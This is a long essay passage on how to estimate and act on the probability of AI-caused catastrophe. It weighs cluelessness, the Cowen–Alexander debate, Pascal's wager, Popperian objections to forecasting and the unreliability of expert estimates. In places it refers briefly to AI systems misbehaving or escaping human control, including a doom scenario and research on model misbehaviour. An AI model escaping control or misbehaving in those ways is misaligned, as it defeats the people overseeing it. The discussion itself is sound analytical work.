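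Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, compares the same charity with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The average wish costs about $7,500, while the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that nets save a young child's life for about $4,500. But Mogensen argues that the evidence about long-run effects is too weak to support any single set of probabilities. If donors prefer a charity only when every reasonable set of probabilities favours it, those who care only about doing the most good need not prefer the nets.

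*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) describes the orthodox Bayesian answer, which is to estimate all the long-run effects precisely anyway and choose the action with the best total. Anyone can do this, but Mogensen objects that the precise numbers would badly understate how little the person knows.

Many proposals about AI have the structure that Greaves describes. A pause in development might give researchers time to solve alignment, or it might hold back careful developers while careless ones catch up. The effects of AI policy are also harder to check than those of the nets. Friederich points out that GiveWell could check whether nets were breeding resistant mosquitoes, distorting local markets, causing unfairness between communities or drawing skilled workers away from more urgent jobs, and it concluded that none was likely to outweigh the benefits. Nobody can study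 a series of past AI catastrophes in the same way. Greaves has suggested that donors respond to cluelessness by working directly on the long-term future, for example by reducing extinction risk, but Friederich replies that this can make the problem worse.

Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, treats cluelessness about the future as only one possible view. On another view, we can reasonably expect good government to help future people and nuclear war to harm them. Chappell argues that someone who gives each view some weight should act on the second, because the first gives no reason to do anything in particular.

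This reasoning works if being clueless means expecting zero effect. A commenter on *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* objects that it fails if being clueless means having a range of estimates. Suppose a person splits their weight evenly between a view on which *r* could be anything from −8% to +8% and a view on which it is +2%. The combined range is −3% to +5%, so the person still can't say whether the action helps.

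### Cowen and Alexander

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen and Scott Alexander disagreed about what to do when nobody can foresee the effects of a technology. Cowen argued in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* that no one is good at predicting the medium- or long-term effects of radical technological change. When printing began, he wrote, nobody foresaw the scientific revolution or the Wars of Religion, yet anyone replaying history would still want the printing press. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, and called AI extinction a distant possibility "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine".

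Cowen also distrusts long arguments about doom. It is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a complicated society will hold together, so he expects people to become more pessimistic the longer they argue, whatever the real risk. This bias is plausible, but Cowen does not measure it.

An obvious objection to pressing ahead with AI is that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. Cowen replied that we can't stay on the ground. Most living Americans grew up with American dominance and without radical technological change, but Cowen thought that period was ending anyway. AI could bring immense benefits, help with other existential risks and extend America's lead over China, and Cowen saw no chance of an international agreement to slow it down. Cowen concluded that "we should take the plunge", but still supported alignment research and had funded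 some of it.

Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander, who then put the chance of extinction at 33%, also expected humanity to survive, but thought uncertainty was a bad reason to expect it. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, people would have no idea what to expect, but they wouldn't conclude that they were safe.

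Alexander tried to find a better version of Cowen's argument. Perhaps Cowen meant that major inventions have never killed everyone. But someone else could count how often a more intelligent hominid species replaced its predecessor and get a rate near 100%. Perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is only one possibility among many. If aliens were coming to Earth, they might be scientists, missionaries or traders in search of uranium, or they might be long dead. If a hundred such stories were treated as equally likely, the one in which the aliens kill everybody would get 1%, and adding another hundred would halve that. Or perhaps Cowen was treating an unproved danger as no danger. Alexander saw that mistake early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when doctors told people to relax because no study had shown that the virus spread between humans.

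Alexander is right that every specific scenario can be unlikely even when extinction is not. If there are 1,000 scenarios with a 0.1% chance each, and 300 of them end in extinction, the chance of extinction is 30%.

But Alexander's own rule for total ignorance has a similar flaw. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%. That answer depends on how people divide the possibilities, just as a prior for doom does. In Greaves's example, someone who knows nothing about the colour of a book gives red a probability of 1/2 if the choices are red and not red, but 1/*n* if there are *n* colours. Total ignorance about AI therefore supports 50% no better than it supports 1%. Alexander's 33% has to rest on arguments about AI in particular, and is only as strong as those arguments.

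Cowen's agnosticism can't justify going ahead with AI either. Cowen's expectation that AI's good effects will considerably outweigh the bad is a forecast, and so is the claim that a slowdown would help China. Cowen's reply about the plane is stronger, because people have to compare building AI with what would happen if they held back. Alexander's starship example raises the same difficulty. Even if there were a one-in-three chance that the aliens were hostile, a government couldn't decide whether to fire on them from that alone, since an attack might turn peaceful visitors into enemies. Alexander gives a good reason not to treat *p* as zero, but anyone who wants to slow AI down also has to answer Cowen's claims about *r*.

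Cowen returned to the subject two months later on the podcast EconTalk. According to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he argued that people who worry about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain. The uncertainty is not a further objection to the expected-loss rule, because *p* already includes it. But lost freedom is part of *c*, and a purely financial estimate would leave it out.

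### How much is at stake

Some people who worry about AI count everyone who might ever live as part of the loss, which makes *L* enormous. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues that a high estimate of existential risk tends to weaken this argument, because if humanity survives one danger, another may soon destroy it.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. If humanity survives this century, it will last five centuries on average, counting this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, raises the chance of getting those five centuries by two percentage points, so the expected gain is 0.02 × 5, or a tenth of a century. If the risk is only 1% in every century, that average rises to 100 centuries, and the same one-tenth cut gains 0.001 × 100, which is also a tenth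 of a century.

An enormous *L* therefore depends on what Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will become very low and stay low. Thorstad thinks this is probably false. Chappell replies that this isn't enough to defeat the argument. If someone gives 99% probability to a model on which the loss is 1 unit and 1% to a model on which it is a million units, the expected loss is about 10,001 units, nearly all of it from the model they think is wrong. Chappell also suggests two ways the hypothesis could come true. People might spread so far across the stars that no single disaster could reach them all, or well-aligned AI might improve humanity's defences more than its weapons.

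Thorstad calls Chappell's reply the "nontrivial probability gambit", and objects that it assigns a probability such as 1% without substantial new evidence. People can invent unlimited claims about the far future, and Thorstad's example is a "time of carols", in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols for ever. Most such claims must have tiny probabilities because they can't all be true. Strong versions of the time of perils hypothesis say that the risk is now 10–20% a century, will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and will stay there for a million years or longer. Thorstad doubts that this combination deserves 1%, and thinks even 10⁻¹⁵ would need an argument. Using the gambit repeatedly also makes the combined probability very small. If an argument needs six independent claims and each is given a probability of 1%, the probability that all six are true is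 10⁻¹².

Chappell answers that Thorstad misread the 1%, which was meant to illustrate how expected value works. Chappell adds that anyone who sincerely thinks the hypothesis has a negligible chance of being true is free to say so, and that the burden of proof doesn't fall on only one side, because people start from different priors.

Chappell is right that a hypothesis can matter to expected value even if it is probably false, but Thorstad is right that this doesn't show its probability is as high as 1%. A commenter on Chappell's post worked out that the risk doesn't have to drop suddenly, so a weaker hypothesis might be easier to defend. Suppose the risk is 10% this century and 10% divided by n in the nth century, which makes it 1% in the tenth and 0.1% in the hundredth. Humanity would then have about a 24% chance of surviving a million centuries.

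Jones's calculation avoids this dispute because it can justify large spending by counting only people alive now. But it is still subject to Thorstad's other doubts about whether AI poses a significant near-term risk and whether anyone can do much to reduce it.

### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth any finite sacrifice. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* compares campaigns about existential risk to this wager and suggests that a billion-dollar campaign for Pascal's wager itself "might be more honest".

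The usual objection to Pascal's wager is that people can imagine many gods, including one who punishes believers and rewards everyone else. In a modern version, Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a vast reward in return. However unlikely you think the stranger is to deliver, they can always promise more.

Both arguments use an enormous reward to make up for a probability people would otherwise ignore. At a *p* of several per cent, the loss doesn't have to be enormous. A 2% risk can justify spending $20,000 per American, based on the value governments already put on a life. Homeowners insure against fires with a yearly chance of 1 in 400. Even people who want to disregard very small probabilities usually set the threshold much lower. Thorstad notes that the Marquis de Condorcet set it at around 1 in 100,000 and the mathematician Émile Borel at around 1 in a million.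 A finite loss also limits what people should spend, while an infinite reward could justify giving up everything. Chappell, for instance, rejects devoting 99.9% of the world's resources to existential risk.

Even when *p* is high, the reasoning can still resemble the wager. If an action is as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one, the possible harm cancels the possible benefit, much as the god who punishes belief cancels the one who rewards it. The chance that an action prevents a catastrophe is also *p* × *r*, which can be far smaller than *p*. For a programme that removes a tenth of a 2% risk, it is 1 in 500. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill have suggested, as a cautious lower figure, a 1 in 100,000 chance that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent an existential catastrophe from AI. If each dollar contributed equally, a $1,000 donation would have a 1 in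 100 billion chance of preventing one. Someone considering only that donation may feel that they face Pascal's wager again, but a government deciding whether to spend the whole $1 billion isn't in that position, because its chance of preventing a catastrophe would be 1 in 100,000.

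## The argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Anyone who weighs an expected loss against a cost needs at least a rough value for *p*. Followers of Karl Popper and David Deutsch argue that nobody can supply one for AI, because its future depends on future discoveries and nobody can know a discovery before someone makes it. If they are right, a p(doom) of 2% has no better basis than one of 50%.

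### Popper's five steps

Popper argued against "historicism", his name for the belief that history follows laws or patterns that people can use to predict its course. He mainly had Marxism in mind. Historicists hoped that a mature science of society would predict revolutions far in advance, as astronomers predict eclipses.

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper condensed his case into five steps, which McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, examines in turn:

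1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
4. Therefore no theory of history can do what theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore the main aim of historicism is misguided, and historicism collapses.

McDonough illustrates the first three steps with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because population was growing faster than the food supply. Malthus couldn't have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control.

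The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper found this step convincing in itself, because if knowledge grows, people can't know today what they will only find out tomorrow. In *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch gave the podcaster Joe Walker an example. Someone forecasting energy production in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, since physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and didn't know it could produce energy. Even if the forecaster had been told about nuclear power, they might have concluded that it would replace fossil fuels and that the planet wouldn't warm. They couldn't have foreseen that an environmental movement would turn people against it.

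Popper admitted that this wasn't a logical proof and worked one out separately. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, this proof shows that no predictor, human or machine, can scientifically predict its own future results. If a computer could print at noon the answer it was going to reach at one o'clock, it would already have reached that answer by noon. The proof doesn't rule out one predictor forecasting another's results, but Popper held that it applies to whole societies, so no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

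Popper accepted some kinds of prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). Economists can predict that a black market will develop if goods are scarce, the state controls prices and nobody punishes illegal trade. A conditional prediction becomes unconditional when people know that its conditions hold, so a doctor who has diagnosed scarlet fever can predict a rash. Popper thought people could make such unconditional predictions over long periods only for systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive. The solar system qualifies because immense distances protect it from interference, but modern society does not.

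Yudkowsky and Soares forecast that if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die. Popper approved of conditional forecasts, but he would have asked for a tested law connecting the condition to the outcome, as medicine connects scarlet fever with a rash, and they don't have one. An unconditional p(doom) is even further from his standard, because it also depends on whether anyone will build superintelligence and what they will have learned by then.

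The forecast may also affect the outcome. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn about capitalism's weaknesses and change their practices to prevent a revolution. Likewise, a warning about AI may fail as a prediction because developers acted on it.

### Why Deutsch rejects probabilities too

Deutsch extends Popper's argument to probability estimates, so it also covers someone who puts p(doom) at 20% without predicting either doom or survival. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in a passage that Zender quotes, Deutsch writes that when new knowledge will significantly affect the course of events, no good explanation can predict even "the probability of an outcome". Zender adds that people in 1900 hadn't thought of nuclear power or the internet at all, rather than considering them unlikely.

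Deutsch thinks people can know a probability only when they understand the physical process behind it. A card player can work out the chance of drawing a fourth ace because shuffling randomises the pack. Astronomers can calculate the chance that something from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years, but Deutsch told Walker that nobody can do this for an object from elsewhere in the galaxy or from the Oort cloud, the distant region where many comets originate. *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. When Walker asked whether people should use such figures to decide which risks to address, Deutsch replied, "Basically, absolutely not," although he thought much of Ord's book contained good arguments that didn't need the numbers.

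Deutsch accepts Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, but he rejects the idea that beliefs are probabilities and that science works by raising people's credence in true theories. Like Popper, he thinks all theories are conjectures, which scientists try to refute. In his view, people should act on a theory that survives because its rivals have become bad explanations, not because it has become more probable. For example, people stay off the motorway because the best explanation of traffic implies that a car would hit them, and they don't first calculate the probability that the cars are holograms.

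He also relies on a result that Popper and the philosopher David Miller published in the 1980s. Suppose someone rolls a die and tells you that the number is even. Your credence that it is a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3. But "it is a six" is equivalent to two claims together, "it is even" and "it is either a six or odd". The evidence raises the probability of the first claim from 1/2 to 1 and lowers that of the second from 2/3 to 1/3. Popper and Miller concluded that evidence never supports the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence.

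Their arithmetic is correct, but a gambler who has bet on a six is still twice as likely to win as before. P(doom), like the bet, concerns whether an event will happen, so the result gives no reason to stop using evidence to revise it. Walker raised a more serious difficulty. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped to develop Bayesian decision theory, thought it made sense only in "small worlds", where people can consider the possibilities in advance. In "large worlds", such as the whole economy, they have to deal with some possibilities as they arise. The future of AI is surely a large world, and leaving out an important outcome will distort the probabilities of all the others.

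### Applying the argument to AI

Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host the podcast *Increments*, have applied Popper's and Deutsch's ideas to p(doom). They object to treating made-up numbers as comparable to measured frequencies. A calculation that combines the two does not show which numbers were measured.

Other followers of Deutsch criticise forecasts of AI progress, including the detailed scenario AI 2027. They say that nobody knows how many discoveries separate present systems from a machine that can create new explanations as people do, so forecasters can't tell how far away such a machine is. They add that larger versions of present systems won't get there without a breakthrough in the philosophy of mind. This last claim is itself a prediction about what future research will and won't find, so it needs the same kind of support as the forecasts they reject.

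One of their examples is Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem. On the morning of 19 September 1994, Wiles was close to giving up when he had the insight that completed the proof. Nobody knew more about the problem, yet he couldn't tell that he was within hours of solving it.

The example shows that experts can't reliably foresee an insight, but not that their estimates are uninformative. Wiles had announced a proof the year before, and only one serious gap remained. A mathematician who thought the theorem more likely to be proved in the 1990s than in the 1950s would have had good reasons, even without knowing how to fill the gap. Even a well-calibrated forecaster should expect some unlikely breakthroughs to happen.

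Defenders of credences have proposed a test. Suppose you can bet either way on whether a commercially viable fusion power station will be running by 2030, and you will win 100 times your stake if you are right. If no probability is better than any other, you should have no preference. Almost everyone has a preference, and by varying the odds we could find the point at which they would switch sides.

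A Popperian who received this challenge agreed to bet, but said that the choice revealed only a feeling, unrelated to the discoveries that fusion still needed. A feeling can't reveal undiscovered physics, but it may reflect what the person knows about budgets, construction times and earlier failures. Anyone can check whether people's feelings about many such questions match what happens. Deutsch's interview with Walker doesn't help settle this, because Deutsch said he didn't know Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting.

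### What people can know about a discovery in advance

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues that step 2 is true only because of how Popper defines future knowledge. If future knowledge means knowledge that people will have later but don't have now, then of course nobody has it now. A professor could likewise tell a class that nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. This is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that the future probably holds many surprises, but this is a conclusion from experience, and Popper had presented it as a matter of logic.

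The argument also depends on how much of a discovery someone has to foresee. In the nineteenth century, Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in the periodic table and predicted the properties of elements that chemists later found. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build it. In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, years before anyone produced one.

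Popperians reply that Mendeleev and Szilard already had the essential knowledge. Mendeleev had discovered the periodic pattern, and the missing elements followed from it. Szilard knew the relevant physics, and the remaining work was largely engineering. A forecaster in 1839 did not know that physics, and so could have said nothing useful about nuclear weapons.

This answer protects step 2 but makes it less useful against forecasts of AI. If everything people manage to foresee counts as engineering, we can't tell in advance which developments are unforeseeable. We still have to ask whether dangerous AI needs an idea nobody has yet, or only more work on existing methods. Someone who believes existing methods are enough is in Szilard's position, and may be right or wrong. Popper's argument can't settle this question, because the answer depends on facts about AI.

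Forecasters can also rely on trends that have continued through many separate inventions. In 1975 Gordon Moore, a founder of the chip-maker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion, about 35 million times as many. That is 25 doublings in 51 years, or one every two years. Moore could make his forecast without being able to describe the machines and materials that chip-makers would need to achieve this.

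Popper answered arguments of this kind by distinguishing scientific laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which last only as long as the conditions that produce them. He gave technical progress as an example of a trend that people mistake for a law. The history of chip speeds supports his warning, since they rose steadily for decades and then almost levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips produced too much heat. Anyone who extrapolates a trend therefore needs to explain why it should continue. Knowing how many transistors a chip has also does little to help predict what people will use them for, as the mainframe maker's experience showed.

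A trend can therefore justify a conditional forecast with wide margins. It can justify much less about the consequences of AI, because the forecaster has to use a measured quantity, such as computing power, to predict something nobody has measured, such as whether a future system will accept human control.

### Pessimism and optimism

Deutsch says that attempts to know the unknowable are biased towards pessimism, because people can imagine future problems using what they already know but can't imagine solutions that depend on ideas nobody has had. His example is the physicist Albert Michelson, who wrote in 1894 that scientists had discovered the most important fundamental laws of physics. Within a few decades, physicists had developed relativity and quantum mechanics.

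Critics ask how Deutsch can know that forecasts are too pessimistic, since he would have to compare them with a right answer that he says nobody knows. If he does know the direction of the error, forecasters can correct for it. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and learns that such estimates tend to be too high should improve their estimate by lowering it, but the bias gives them no reason to stop having one.

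Deutsch can answer that the bias comes from the method. Anyone who imagines new dangers but only old solutions will overestimate the danger, whatever the future holds. That is a fair criticism of forecasters who do it, but people in 1900 couldn't imagine nuclear weapons either, so today's knowledge also leaves out future dangers. Deutsch himself told Walker that nineteenth-century writers were more likely to overestimate progress than to underestimate it, and that a rigid pessimism set in during the twentieth century. If so, the bias depends on the intellectual fashion of the time at least as much as on the attempt to know the unknowable.

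Deutsch has another reason for optimism. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares new technologies to balls drawn from an urn, in which white balls are safe and a black ball would destroy civilisation. Deutsch objects that each white ball reduces the number of black ones, because knowledge makes people better able to deal with dangers they haven't yet met. If every new technology had a 1% chance of destroying civilisation, the chance of surviving 100 of them would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the risk started at 1% and each safe technology reduced the next one's risk by a twentieth, the chance of surviving all 100 would be about 82%.

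But nobody knows how much protection the next discovery will bring, or whether it will come in time. Deutsch argues that at least five other human species could create explanations and that all of them died out for lack of a little more knowledge, while no civilisation has ever perished from too much science. Alexander instead used extinct human species to suggest that more intelligent newcomers replace their predecessors. Only one civilisation has ever had advanced science, so its survival so far is weak evidence that science is safe.

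*the beginning of infinity optimism* (2017) quotes Deutsch describing his optimism as "a way of explaining failure, not of prophesying success". He told the science journalist John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that all evils are due to lack of knowledge and that only the laws of physics limit what people can learn. These claims imply that people could solve the problem of dangerous AI, but not that they will solve it before they build such AI, so someone with a p(doom) of 90% could accept them.

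*The Principle of Optimism*, which reproduces part of Deutsch's book, makes a related argument about a prisoner hoping to escape. The prisoner might be saved in many ways, and even if each is unlikely, only one has to happen. The prisoner also can't plan on the assumption that nobody will ever have the idea that would make escape possible. This resembles the argument that there are many routes to doom, but applied to survival. If ten independent routes to safety each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 65%. But that calculation requires probabilities for events that depend on new ideas.

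Confident optimists therefore face the same objection as confident pessimists. Some of Deutsch's followers predict that life will become richer, healthier and safer, with no apocalypse and no sudden leap to superintelligence. They also expect a machine that understands the world better than people do to have better morals. Both are predictions about what future minds will know and do. Deutsch himself is more careful. When Walker asked about his book's passage on achieving immortality within a few lifetimes, he said that if he had written that people would solve ageing by a certain date, it was a prophecy and he shouldn't have written it. He said he had meant that no known law of nature prevents people from solving it.

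### What the argument rules out

Popper's argument counts strongly against detailed forecasts. If a scenario describes which breakthroughs will occur, in what order, and how people will respond, it can be right about undiscovered ideas only by luck. Writers can still use such a scenario to explore what could happen, as Yudkowsky and Soares do with their story about Sable.

The argument also counts against near certainty. Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom at 99.5% if someone builds superintelligence, which leaves only 0.5% for everything people might learn first that would make it safe. LeCun's estimate of below 0.01% leaves almost nothing for dangers that nobody has thought of. Either could be right, but each needs to explain why new knowledge is so unlikely to change the outcome.

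The argument shows that people can't know the content of future discoveries, but not that a rough credence such as 10% is meaningless. Deutsch's conclusion also requires that nothing people know now can make one outcome more credible than another, and Deutsch himself doesn't reason that way. He says that human knowledge could one day change the orbit of Mars, but that this would take extreme changes in the human condition, whereas people are already changing the Earth's atmosphere. He also accepts that someone foresaw the end of the Soviet Union, a large historical event that depended on what people came to believe. He praises *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* for explaining why the Soviet system couldn't last, and says its prediction was correct, though a few years early.

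Deutsch would say that this was legitimate because the author had a good explanation. He means one that is hard to vary, so that people can't change its details without spoiling its account of the facts, and whose rivals have failed. The case for near-certain doom doesn't yet meet this standard. Barnett and colleagues explain the same misbehaviour in AI models by human drives instead of alien ones, and nobody has refuted either account. No theory that AI will be safe meets the standard either. Deutsch's method provides no way to judge how seriously to take each explanation while several survive, and people use credences to try to do that.

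His objection still applies to the precision of the answer. No explanation of AI shows that 10% is correct and 5% is wrong, so either figure is a judgement that another informed person could reasonably dispute. Masrani and Chugg are right that such a number shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

Popper's alternative to prophecy was "piecemeal social engineering", in which people pursue one goal at a time, watch for unintended effects and correct their mistakes. This suits an unforeseeable future as long as people survive their mistakes. Those who fear AI think a single mistake could leave nobody able to correct it. Deutsch doesn't advise waiting for a probability before preparing for such dangers. He told Walker that humanity should be creating the knowledge to build a fleet of nuclear-powered spaceships, in case an asteroid arrives from a direction for which nobody can calculate the odds.

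## How a probability is put on an event that has never happened

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three known ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right. The forecaster can count how often similar events have happened, calculate the probability from a model of how the event would come about, or ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, but argue that none of these methods gives a figure for human extinction from AI that governments should rely on.

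### Past cases and models

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Those could be drivers of the same age, in the same city or with the same car. No single reference class is correct, but the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. The choice matters more in politics. When Greece looked likely to leave the eurozone in 2015, no country had ever left. Philip Tetlock argued that forecasters could still treat a departure as a case of a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

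Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction caused by AI is very different from anything on record. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent AI, or to lose control of it.

Even thousands of past cases may not be enough to estimate the probability of a much larger event. The blogger titotal uses terrorism as an example in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Researchers recorded the deaths in more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that larger attacks become rarer in a regular pattern called a power law. titotal extended the trend to an attack that kills everyone and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years, but advised readers not to take the figure seriously. The data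 cover about three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the extrapolation covers seven more. If the trend line curved down very slightly, the estimate would be at least 1,000 times lower. The exponent, which sets how quickly large attacks become rarer, also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period. Over seven orders of magnitude, that difference changes the estimate by a factor of 10^(1.5 × 7), or about 30 billion.

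A reliable model can make up for missing cases. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Narayanan and Kapoor are pessimistic about extinction estimates but make one exception, for asteroids. Scientists can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Using physics and data from nuclear tests, they can also estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and destroy world agriculture. Like the terrorism estimate, this goes beyond the data, but the process it models is purely physical.

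Nobody has a comparable model of AI. Some forecasters estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as many computations as a human brain, and then guessing how many the brain performs. Even if the assumption and the guess were both right, we still wouldn't know whether people could control the AI. Carlsmith's six steps describe a mechanism, but he had to judge the probability of each step himself.

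A commenter on the essay adds that human choices make AI risk harder to estimate. An estimate of asteroid risk can assume that nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, but an estimate of AI risk can't assume that people do nothing, because AI exists only if people build it. Companies that build it also try to make it controllable, because customers want products that do what they ask. Two people who agree about the technology may therefore give different estimates because they assume different amounts of safety work.

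### Trusting the forecaster

Without past cases or a model, forecasters have to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found speculation instead of quantitative models. Some of the reasons were that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and wipe out humanity by accident, or that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. A forecaster with a model would still have to guess how likely the model was to be wrong, because that probability can't be calculated from the model itself.

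Narayanan and Kapoor argue that being right about other things isn't enough to make a forecaster credible about an unprecedented event. Even an excellent record on elections, they say, wouldn't make anyone believe a forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. They also argue that it is hard to tell from ordinary scores whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, and the true probabilities in each set are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before F was 95% likely to be ahead.

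That number is so large partly because F and G answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. Suppose instead that both answered the same 1,000 questions about events with true probabilities between 0 and 1%. About five would happen, while G's forecasts would imply ten, and F would usually have the better score. People can therefore detect a habit of exaggerating small risks if they have many small risks to check. The objection about aliens still stands, because skill at forecasting a thousand other rare events might not carry over to AI.

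Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic rule also gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a number near the top of their range. They explain in a note that the rule in fact rewards reporting the average. Someone who thought the risk was equally likely to be 5% or one in a million would report about 2.5%. That is the right figure to use when weighing expected losses, so it doesn't exaggerate the risk.

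They find the reasons why estimates might be too low less persuasive, and they leave those reasons out because they put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI. This may be a good rule for governments, but it can't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

### Why the guesses differ so much

When the tournament's organisers asked AI experts for the probability of extinction by 2030, the answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Weak data is one of titotal's eight explanations for such a spread. Another is that a probability can be as small as anyone likes, so a bad guess can be wrong by any number of orders of magnitude. By contrast, someone who doesn't know the population of Tanzania can still be sure that it is between 10,000 and roughly a billion, which limits the error to about five orders of magnitude.

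People also mistake high estimates for modest ones. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance of a giant eruption at the Yellowstone supervolcano in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's answer is about 700 times too high.

titotal finds the same mistake in an argument about asteroid defence, which said it would be overconfident to put the chance of someone deliberately steering an asteroid into the Earth this century below 1 in 10,000. Very few people would want to kill billions. Those who did would need the help of dozens or hundreds of others, and hitting the Earth is harder than missing it. Ignorance of the details doesn't make such an event likely. But titotal can correct Ed only because geologists have studied Yellowstone, and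 nobody has a similar figure for AI with which to correct a guess of 5% or of one in a million.

The format of a question can matter even more. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute told people from the same sample that the chance of being killed by lightning was 1 in 300,000, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency of uncertain people to stay close to numbers they have just seen. The lightning example may have lowered the answers, but asking for a percentage may also raise them, because people seldom use percentages below 1. At least one of the medians must be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and the experiment can't show which.

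Errors multiply in a calculation with many steps. If each of six probabilities could be twice or half what it should be, their product could be up to 64 times too high or too low. Biases can also raise or lower an estimate. Films about killer robots make an AI attack easier to imagine, so people may overestimate its likelihood, while expecting the future to resemble the present may make them underestimate it. AI safety researchers may also overestimate the risk because they prefer to believe that they are saving the world, not just fixing software.

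Groups can then make a poor guess look like knowledge. Suppose a respected thinker writes a report on a new danger, such as mirror bacteria (artificial bacteria built from mirror-image molecules), and puts the risk at 5%. Other people use that number as the starting point for their own estimates, and 5% soon becomes the moderate position. If the first person had written 0.1%, the group might have settled there. titotal concludes that the estimates are too uncertain to be informative. The eight explanations support that conclusion more strongly for a bare number than for an estimate given with reasons that other people can examine.

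### When the evidence doesn't settle it

People who start from different guesses can still come to agree if they see enough evidence. Bayes's theorem describes how far each piece of evidence should move them. The rule is simplest in odds, where a probability of 1% is 1 to 99 and a probability of 90% is 9 to 1:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after taking the evidence into account. If the evidence is equally probable under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds should not change.

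An argument from 2026 uses this rule to show why p(doom) estimates may never converge. In it, a probability is "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same figure on the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical because routine observations keep testing the theories behind it. On this argument, the probability of an AI catastrophe is "non-canonical" because rival worldviews predict nearly the same present. In one worldview, a misaligned AI that kills everyone is the natural outcome, and safety would need a special explanation. In another, institutions adapt to new technology as usual, so disaster would need one. Both worldviews are consistent with another year of better AI without a catastrophe.

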